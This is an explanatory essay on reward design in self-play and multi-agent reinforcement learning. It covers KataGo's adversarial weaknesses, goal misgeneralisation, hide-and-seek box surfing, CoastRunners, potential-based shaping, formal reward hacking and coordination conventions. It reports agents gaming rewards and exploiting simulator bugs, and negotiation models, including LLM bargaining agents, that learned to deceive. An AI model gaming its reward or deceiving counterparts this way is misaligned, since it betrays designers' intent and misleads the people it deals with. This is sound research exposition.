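Work on KataGo's known blind spots continued after these tests. KataGo's *Extra Networks* (2025) warns that one privately tuned network may lack some of the fixes still being added through 2025. The main training run was still producing new networks in April 2026, and its developers have since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that the new networks play better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Stronger ordinary play does not show whether they are harder to exploit. Earlier versions also improved and learned to resist known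 attacks, but then lost to adversaries trained specifically against them.

### A mistaken judgement or a mistaken goal?

KataGo's losses might look like goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a single-player platform game with randomly generated levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded an agent only for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it, skilfully avoiding obstacles on its way to the right-hand end.

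In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward, as with the lines through the centre in noughts and crosses. Putting the coin elsewhere in a few per cent of those levels greatly reduced the problem. CoinRun rewards only the final result but does not involve self-play, so it is evidence about training on outcomes in too narrow a range of situations.

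The same researchers found a related failure in a game where agents earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one made sense. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they could not use, pursuing what had been a means to the reward even when it no longer helped them earn it.

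In the ring attack, KataGo loses stones that it needs in order to win, while estimating that it is almost certain to win. It is wrong about the result of its moves, and its behaviour does not suggest an alternative goal comparable to that of the CoinRun agent, which reliably brings about a different result from the intended one.

The distinction is less sharp for positions that KataGo's search cannot resolve. There it follows whatever predicted a win during training, which could be described as a mistaken goal, such as building large connected groups. The effect of more search is a better guide to its goal. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo lost to an earlier version of the ring adversary and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a winning move in eight with 500,000. More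 search brought its choices closer to the designer's goal. With the same extra search, an agent whose goal was to reach the end of a CoinRun level would get there more reliably but still miss the coin.

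## Simulated worlds and the effect of intermediate rewards

The moves that beat KataGo surprised its developers, but each one was legal in Go. A board game's rules list everything a player may do, so a program can only choose from that list. A physics simulator has no such list; it calculates what happens when a simulated player pushes, grabs or climbs something, and its code may allow actions the designers never thought of.

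*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when the AI company OpenAI used self-play to train agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world.

### Hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an arena with three to nine boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms that change from game to game. Agents can move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

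Each game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. At each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders used the preparation time to push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter and climb over. About 10 million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building anything.

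Baker and colleagues expected the sequence to end here. But by 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb onto the box and ride it across the arena to the shelter, a trick known as box surfing. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building a shelter, at 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019).

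The reward stayed the same throughout, but each team's new strategy changed what the other had to learn. Seekers had little use for ramps until the hiders built shelters. Once the seekers began climbing the ramps, the hiders had more reason to lock them. The strategies that emerged also depended on how varied the arenas were. With one agent per team and no walls, only two of the six stages appeared. With less variety, the hiders sometimes ran away, carrying a box as a shield.

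The agents' building skill seems to have been closely tied to hiding. When Baker and colleagues gave them a separate task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the agents learned it slightly more slowly than a network that started from random parameters. The researchers suspect that the agents' network had stored its skills in a tangled form that was hard to reuse.

### What the simulator allowed

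Box surfing works because an agent in the simulator moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it holds on to the box beneath it, the box moves too. A real person standing on a crate cannot slide it along by pulling at it, because their feet push back on the crate just as hard.

The agents found other gaps of this kind. According to the technology site Packt Hub, which repeats OpenAI's own list, seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. Hiders learned to remove ramps from the arena. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, they shoved the ramps through the walls at a certain angle. A ramp outside the arena is as useless to the seekers as a locked one, so the reward did not favor the method the designers had in mind.

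The designers added the −10 penalty for leaving the arena because hiders had occasionally learned to take a box and keep running for the rest of the game. A hider far away behind a box is well hidden, so it earned the full reward. With the penalty, a hider outside the arena gets at best 1 − 10 = −9 for that step, compared with −1 for being seen inside it. Staying in the arena is therefore better even for a hider that has nowhere to hide.

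A penalty like this discourages one behaviour, but the learner may find a way round it. In a variant of the game, the hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food, and their reward fell whenever a seeker ate one. While the seekers were still frozen, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. The game already penalised hiders for going close to the walls after the preparation time. When the researchers applied this penalty from the start, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner. They needed twice as much training to learn this, but the strategy was essentially the same.

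Whether these tricks count as specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted. Baker and colleagues wanted to show that competition produces new strategies, and box surfing did show that. They also wanted agents to learn skills that would work with real boxes, and box surfing would not. They present it as one of six stages of increasingly skilled play, then list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that future simulators should prevent. Baker told Quanta Magazine that nobody had expected it to happen, "but it was exciting when it did."

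### How far the reward was from outcome-only

OpenAI's hide-and-seek used self-play, but its reward was not outcome-only. Teams received a reward at each of 144 steps instead of once at the end, and neither team won or lost the game as a whole. A team that stayed hidden for 134 steps and was visible for 10 got a total of 124. OpenAI also discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, so the last reward was worth about three-quarters of the first.

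Still, OpenAI rewarded the objective itself, whereas rewarding captures in chess rewards a means of winning. If OpenAI had added up the 144 rewards without discounting and given the total after the last step, the best strategies would have been the same, although the agents would have found it harder to work out which of their actions had helped. Hiders that removed the ramps or ran away with a box would also have earned just as much. Rewarding every step probably made these tricks easier to discover, but they would have been worth using even if the only reward had been +1 for staying hidden until the end.

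### Games that might never end

Intermediate rewards help because a learner that acts at random may take a very long time to reach any result. Chinese Checkers is an extreme case. Each player tries to move all their pieces into the opposite corner, but there are no captures and pieces can move backwards, so a game between two random players can go on forever.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers with Heuristics, Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tried to train an AlphaZero-style program from random play on a small board with six pieces a side. They stopped a game once 100 moves had passed without either player getting another piece into the far corner, then added up how many rows each player's pieces had advanced. A player more than three rows ahead received +1 and the opponent −1. Otherwise the game was a draw.

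This reward still came once, at the end, but it no longer measured who had won. Hide-and-seek was almost the reverse, since its reward measured the right thing but came at every step. After about two days of training, the program won none of its 100 games against the researchers' main program. Liu and colleagues partly blame the reward, because very different final positions could earn the same +1. They also blame a shortage of training data, since almost every game reached the move limit.

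The main program kept the ordinary reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers first trained it to imitate a simple player that always made the longest forward move, then switched to self-play. This gave it finished games to learn from without changing what counted as winning. It beat the simple player in 271 of 300 games and a proficient human in 63 of 100. The two programs differed in their early training as well as their reward, so comparing them does not show how much damage the changed reward did.

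In a few games that it was about to lose, the main program kept its last pieces in its own corner. The opponent has to fill that corner to win, so the game could not end and the players abandoned it. Unlike the program that paused Tetris, this one had trained through self-play on wins and losses, so its behavior is better evidence that such training can lead to stalling. However, at most six games in 400 ended this way. Liu and colleagues attribute the behavior to the program's search, which could predict the loss.

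### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers who want to add intermediate rewards can do so without changing which policy is best, if they choose the bonuses in a particular way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced the method, called potential-based shaping. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns a bonus of

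F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The learner gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves to a less promising one.

Over three moves, from s₀ to s₃, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The terms for s₂ cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In an episode of any length, only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the designer sets the potential of every finished game to 0, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner did. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

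The same argument works from the middle of a game. Whichever move the learner makes from s, its future bonuses add up to −Φ(s), so they cannot change how the moves rank. This holds however an opponent plays, so the result carries over to self-play.

This repairs the chess reward that led a learner to take a queen and lose. If the potential is the player's lead in material and there is no discounting, taking the queen earns 9 points. If the player is then checkmated while nine points ahead, the potential drops from 9 to 0, so the player loses those 9 points and 1 more for the defeat, for a return of −1. Ignoring the queen and giving checkmate returns +1.

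*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example of what goes wrong with other bonuses. Four stops are in a row, with a goal beyond the last. Each step between stops loses 1 point, and stepping from the last stop to the goal earns 100. A designer might add 3 points for every step to the right between stops to encourage progress. A step right then earns 2 points and a step left loses 1, so stepping back and forth earns a net 1 point each time.

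Alternatively, the designer could give the four stops potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A step right still earns 3 extra points, but a step left now costs 3 extra. These are the returns for a learner that starts at the first stop:

| Route | No bonus | +3 for each step right | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
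| Ten steps back on the way | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential-based bonus adds 9 to the total reward of every route, so going straight to the goal is still best. The goal's potential does not have to be 0 here, because there is only one ending and no discounting. With the simple bonus, every detour increases the total reward, and a learner with unlimited time would get the most reward by never reaching the goal.

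In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal.

A potential-based bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, so the learner cannot learn anything from it about what the designer wants. It only affects how quickly the learner finds that policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, the bonus has the same effect as starting the learner with better estimates of value. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, as Klassen notes, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train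 the learner.

A learner may not find a good policy even when intermediate rewards leave the ranking of policies unchanged. Liu and colleagues trained another Chinese Checkers program, this time against the simple forward-moving player instead of itself. It received 10 points for a win, plus a small reward for each row a piece moved forwards and a small penalty for each row it moved backwards. These bonuses are close to potential-based, because moving forwards and then back earns nothing overall. But the program concentrated on one piece and neglected others, which the opponent then blocked, and the games almost always ended in a tie. Liu and colleagues think that the program pursued the immediate rewards and, because it rarely finished a game, had little chance to learn about the reward for winning.

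Many designers don't use the method. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used simpler bonuses without the guarantee.

### The boat race

The best-known failure of such bonuses comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play it. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing.

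The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It still scored about 20% higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. As the table above shows, the boat earns reward from the reappearing targets on every lap, whereas a potential-based bonus would total zero over a lap (without discounting) because the boat ends where it started.

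The boat agent did not play against copies of itself, and it received points throughout the race. Its behavior is therefore not evidence of what self-play or trying to win by any means leads to, although people sometimes cite it that way. A reward for finishing first would have given the agent no reason to circle in the lagoon, but it might not have been able to learn from that reward, since a boat that steers at random may rarely finish.

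### Shaped rewards that worked

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy a building in the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. OpenAI's first Dota program played one against one. When OpenAI presented it, Irpan (2017) assumed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that the reward had to include more than the result, writing that learning from wins and losses alone "would be insane".

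OpenAI Five, OpenAI's later program for the full team game, learned through self-play, but its reward depended on more than the result. It played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their goal was to beat professionals, but that they also rewarded the program for other things, such as collecting resources, and took heroes' deaths into account. Team members who knew the game chose these rewards at the start of the project and made only minor changes later.

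Berner and colleagues loosely modelled the rewards on potential-based shaping, and they acknowledge that its guarantee does not apply to these rewards. As a further precaution, they subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's own. If both teams spend a few minutes collecting gold without fighting and every hero earns 0.5, the subtraction reduces each hero's reward to 0, so a team gains only by collecting more than its opponents. Without the subtraction, both teams would be rewarded, and a policy that plays both sides could learn to avoid fighting.

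The researchers also changed how the heroes on a team shared their rewards. Early in training, each hero was rewarded mostly for what it did itself, which made it easier to learn which actions led to reward (credit assignment). Later, the heroes shared more of the reward, so that helping a teammate could be worth a sacrifice. This later setting was closer to what the designers wanted.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although human players abandoned many of those games. Berner and colleagues consider the added rewards important for this success. The results are a good test of whether those rewards had drawn the program away from winning, since its human opponents had no interest in them. However, the results do not show that the rewards were harmless, because a program trained differently might have won more often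 or more quickly.

Having an opponent probably helped keep OpenAI Five from failing as the boat did. A team that left to collect gold would give the other side a chance to attack, while nothing in the boat race penalized circling. This protection is limited in self-play because the opponent learns from the same imperfect reward. If both sides had overvalued gold, neither would have had much reason to attack while the other collected it.

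### When is a substitute reward safe?

A reward that stands in for what the designer wants is called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of when a proxy can mislead. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

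J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the opposite, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. The robot can raise its reward only by cleaning at least one more of those two rooms, and the owner loses at most a clean kitchen in exchange.

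That holds only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy always cleans only the attic, so its proxy and true returns are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time, for a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy even though its true return is lower. This can happen because randomness lets a policy give up a little of the reward the proxy measures for a lot of the reward it leaves out.

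Skalse and colleagues' main result holds in every environment. If policies can act at random in any way, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets the first condition because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. For a finite set of policies, such as those that never act at random, other unhackable pairs always exist.

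A reward for winning can also rank programs differently from the designer if the designer cares about anything besides winning. Suppose the designer of a chess program values a quick win at 1.1, a slow win at 1 and a loss at −1, but rewards only the result, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A program that always wins slowly has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. A program that wins quickly 99% of the time and loses the rest has a proxy return of 0.98 and a true return of about 1.08. The first program therefore earns more reward, even though the designer would prefer the second.

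This is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition requires only that a reversal exist somewhere among all possible policies. It doesn't measure how likely training is to run into one or how much harm it would do. In the chess example, the designer loses 0.08. Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative and leave open how to tell when a hackable proxy is safe enough in practice.

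### More capable learners

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as learners become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting restrictions during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and measured how well the agents did on the true objective. In the main comparison, they varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the task.

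Larger networks usually earned more of the proxy reward. For five of the nine proxies, training led to poor results on the true objective, and for four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car that had to join a busy motorway. The true objective included short journey times, while the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the cars on the motorway, which far outnumbered the stopped one, no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped car never reached their destination.

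More capable agents did not always do worse on the true objective. In Riverraid, the true objective was the game's score, and one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting.

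None of these experiments used self-play, so they are evidence about proxies in general. But the same pattern appeared in hide-and-seek, where box surfing emerged only after 380 million games. If the researchers had stopped after 110 million games, when the hiders had learned to lock up the ramps, they would have had no reason to suspect that the simulator allowed box surfing. More capability can hurt when the reward is only roughly right, but it helps when the reward is right. KataGo's choices moved closer to its designer's goal when it searched more, because its reward was the result its designer wanted.

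### When to reward only the result

Rewarding only the result is safer when the designer would accept any way of achieving it and the learner achieves it often enough to learn. Go and chess suit this approach because their rules define the winner and the legal moves, and with a move limit even random games end. Self-play also helps, because two equally weak players produce both wins and losses from the start. A learner controlling a boat or robot alone may fail a million times without one success.

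If results are too rare, designers can make them more common without rewarding anything else. Liu and colleagues first had their program imitate a simple player, although they suspect that this led it to make too many long forward moves. Designers can also train the network to predict other features of the result, as in KataGo. If they still need intermediate rewards, potential-based ones carry the least risk, because a badly chosen potential may slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. Any other bonus needs a test like OpenAI Five's, in which the final program has to achieve the real objective against opponents who do not share its reward.

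Potential-based shaping doesn't help when the outcome reward omits something the designer wants. It preserves the best policies for a reward whether or not that reward is flawed, so it cannot teach a program to win quickly or to leave the ramps in the arena. The designer has to add such goals to the reward, with a penalty for violating them, or build them into the rules of the simulated world. Someone first has to notice the problem, which is hard to do from the reward alone. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards in a game between learners can stay level whether both sides are improving or neither is. They discovered how the agents were using the boxes and ramps by watching them play.

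## Games in which the players can both gain

In chess, Go and hide-and-seek, whatever one side gains, the other loses, which makes self-play more dependable. A two-player zero-sum game has a single value, v, which is the first player's average result when both sides play perfectly. Suppose two pairs of learners both reach unexploitable strategies, x and y in one pair and x′ and y′ in the other. If x plays against y′, the first player still averages v, because x guarantees at least v and y′ allows at most v. Skill learned against a copy therefore carries over to unfamiliar opponents, except where the learner falls short of perfect play, as KataGo does.

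When both players can gain, a strategy that is perfect with one partner may be useless with another. Take a game in which two players choose left or right without communicating:

| | Partner chooses left | Partner chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses left** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **Player chooses right** | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. If one policy plays both seats and chooses left with probability p, the players match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The slope of this function is 4p − 2, so training pushes p up if it starts above ½ and down if it starts below. A pair that starts at 0.51 ends up always choosing left, and a pair that starts at 0.49 ends up always choosing right. Both pairs score 1, but a player from one pair matched with a player from the other scores 0.

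Both ways of playing are Nash equilibria because neither player can gain by switching alone. The reward gives no reason to prefer one to the other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in using "convention" for this kind of self-sustaining solution to a coordination problem, such as driving on the left.

A partner's mistakes also matter more than an opponent's. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In a competitive game, a program expects a reward of 3 against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In a cooperative game, it expects 8 with a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner errs.

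### Negotiating in English

A language is also a convention, and a reward for good deals does not require negotiators to use English. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a Facebook study, trained neural networks to divide five to seven books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each network received only its own values for the items, which were worth 10 points in total. It scored the value of its share, or 0 if the two networks failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then learned from their own scores.

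When the researchers updated both negotiators from the results of their negotiations, the language diverged from human language. The reward did not correct this, because the two copies only had to understand each other. The researchers therefore kept one negotiator fixed as the original imitation model and trained the other, making one update from the human dialogues after every four updates from results. They call the method self-play, although only one negotiator learned in the version they tested.

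They also tried giving the negotiators look-ahead, in which the program simulated how the conversation might end after each of ten possible messages. These are the average scores out of 10, counting failed negotiations as 0:

| Negotiator | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Trained on results | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
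| Imitation with look-ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Trained on results, with look-ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Training on results raised scores by 1.7 points against the training partner but lowered them by 0.4 points against people. Repeating the same demand worked well on the imitation model, but people often preferred no deal to giving in. When the last negotiator reached a deal with a person, it got better terms, 8.0 points to 7.1, but it reached far fewer deals.

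Lewis and colleagues also report that their models learned to deceive. In one dialogue, only the hats were worth points to the model, but it asked for the books as well. It then gave up the books as if making a concession, and got all 10 points. The reward did not discourage this. But people also open negotiations by asking for more than they want, and the researchers report "numerous cases" of deception without saying how often the imitation model did the same.

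That comparison also matters for newer systems, because a language model may deceive before anyone trains it on results. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) evaluated and fine-tuned language models as bargaining agents and found strategic deception. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), competing bidding agents had deception rates above 84% even when their instructions did not mention deception. When explicitly permitted to deceive, they deceived more but were no more successful.

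### Hanabi and other-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards in each of five colours in order, from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. They lose one of three lives each time someone plays a wrong card. A player can use a turn and one of a limited number of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Since hints are scarce, good partners give them extra meanings.

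Self-play can settle on these meanings arbitrarily. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) trained 30 runs on a tiny version of the game, each starting from different random values. Different runs produced different conventions, and players from incompatible runs failed to coordinate.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured the problem in the full game. They trained 12 agents by the same self-play method, varying the network's design and its random starting values. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when playing with one another. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", which its partner understood as "play your second card".

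Their remedy, other-play, trains an agent to do well with partners that may have settled arbitrary choices differently. It looks for the policy that maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where J is the expected return, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours. One player may see a red card where the other sees a blue one, so "red means play your newest card" stops working as a private code.

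Hu and colleagues explain the idea with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one, and they receive a reward only if they choose the same lever. The reward is 1 for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Ordinary self-play learns to pull one of the nine and earns 1 with its own partner. But a stranger has no reason to favour the same one, so the expected reward with a stranger is only 1/9. Relabelling the levers can swap any of the nine with each other, but not with the tenth, because its reward is different. Other-play therefore chooses the tenth lever, which avoids an arbitrary choice among the nine and earns 0.9 with anyone who reasons the same way.

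The method works only if there is some such difference. In the left-or-right game, relabelling swaps the only two options, and every policy has an expected score of ½. Two strangers can do no better without something outside the game, such as a shared habit.

In Hanabi, other-play raised agents' average score with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32, while their scores with copies of themselves hardly changed. When agents also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable, they averaged 17.65 with these partners even without other-play, and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues think the prediction task encouraged agents to act on what they knew about the cards. Other-play did not remove every private code, because an agent could still use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

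The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with an established self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games, although that agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values. An agent can therefore coordinate well with unfamiliar agents of the same kind and still coordinate poorly with people. The experiment was small, and the two agents were trained in somewhat different set-ups, so other-play may not account for the whole difference.

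A later method, off-belief learning, first trains agents to take past actions only at face value, then adds further interpretation in stages. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language models on the same problem, using games with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback, much like the levers.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues studied how agents coordinate with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for each soup. The reward was therefore shared but not outcome-only. Early in training, the agents also received small rewards for steps such as putting an onion in the pot, which the researchers gradually reduced to zero.

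One study of a cooking game compared agents that had trained with copies of themselves, within a population of other agents, or with a model of human play. Each of 60 people played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two.

The self-play agents' habits explain some of the difference. In one kitchen with two pots, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction and kept bumping into their partner until the person gave way. These habits caused no problems when an agent played with a copy of itself. The differences between agents were smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around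 the agents' habits.

The human model might have helped only because its erratic play exposed agents to more situations. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, because training within a population should also have provided variety but did not solve the problem. But agents that all train together in a population can share habits.

Later work looked for more useful kinds of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent with partners that followed deliberately different conventions, then tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, this agent was the only one of four to score significantly above 3.25, the average people achieved with an expert human partner. *CooT* (2025) instead trains a transformer to adapt to its partner during play.

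Training with partners who follow different conventions is not enough if the eventual partner wants something the reward omits. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person prefers making tomato soup, although onion soup scores more points. An agent that had trained with a pool of reward-maximising partners ignored this preference and added onions to the person's tomatoes, which produced a worthless soup. Its training partners had made the highest-scoring soup in different ways, but none had preferred another soup. If the designer wanted the agent to assist people, points were the wrong measure of its success.

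### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven countries compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. In the no-press version, players cannot talk. One player's gain is still a loss to the others as a group, but two players can both gain at the expense of the other five, so the guarantee for two-player games does not apply.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives an example in which France orders a unit from Paris to Burgundy while Germany orders one there from Munich. The units are equally strong, so both moves fail. If a French unit in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and succeeds. Players can also support another country's move, but everyone writes orders at the same time, so allies have to guess which move to support. Players can develop conventions about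 which region to attack, or about who attacks and who supports.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, with no human games and no intermediate rewards. They first tested it on a two-country version of Diplomacy, with France against Austria. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

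The seven-player results were very different. The researchers put one program against six copies of another, so a score of about 14.3% would mean equal performance. SearchBot is an earlier program based on human games:

| Single program | Six opponents | Single program's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA run | DORA | 3.2% |
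| Self-play starting from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play starting from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well when copies of itself filled the other seats and badly when it was the only copy. Its two training runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting values, yet the agent from the second run struggled against six copies of the agent from the first. This would be surprising if DORA were simply a weak player. The results better fit the explanation that the two agents learned different conventions, although they don't identify the conventions that clashed.

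Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tried to keep self-play close to human conventions. Their program, Diplodocus, calculates its moves as if each player were maximising

u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ),

where u is the expected reward, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D measures how far the player's policy π departs from it. The number λ sets how much this matters. If two moves are equally good, the second term decides, and a player uses each as often as people do. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time, but the other is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, a player would choose the better move 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it would choose it more than 99.9% of the time. Diplodocus assumes that players differ in λ, and mostly uses a very small value for its own moves. It can therefore expect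 others to follow human habits without copying human mistakes.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. The two versions had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to establish that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but it was clearly a better partner and rival for people than DORA was. Diplodocus also learned through self-play, so the remedy was to add information about which conventions people use to the self-play training.

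### Harming each other, or the customer

Players can fail to coordinate even though both would prefer to match. In a social dilemma, each player has a reason to do something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Suppose two players collect apples and can attack each other. If neither attacks, both earn 3. If only one does, the attacker earns 4 and the victim 1. If both attack, they earn 2 each. Attacking earns one point more whatever the other player does, so players who each maximise their own result end up with 2 instead of 3.

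A policy that plays against a copy of itself will still learn to attack if training holds the other seat's move fixed while it improves each seat, as GameSmith's does. Rewarding each player with the total for both would change that, because staying peaceful would then earn 6 instead of 5 with a peaceful partner, and 5 instead of 4 with an attacking one.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied dilemmas that unfold over many moves. In their game Gathering, two agents earned a point for each apple they collected. They could also fire a beam that earned nothing directly but temporarily removed the other agent from the game. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful, but learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more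 cooperative in another game, where two wolves earned more for catching prey together. Neither game involved self-play, since each agent had its own network and adapted to the other, and both games gave rewards during play.

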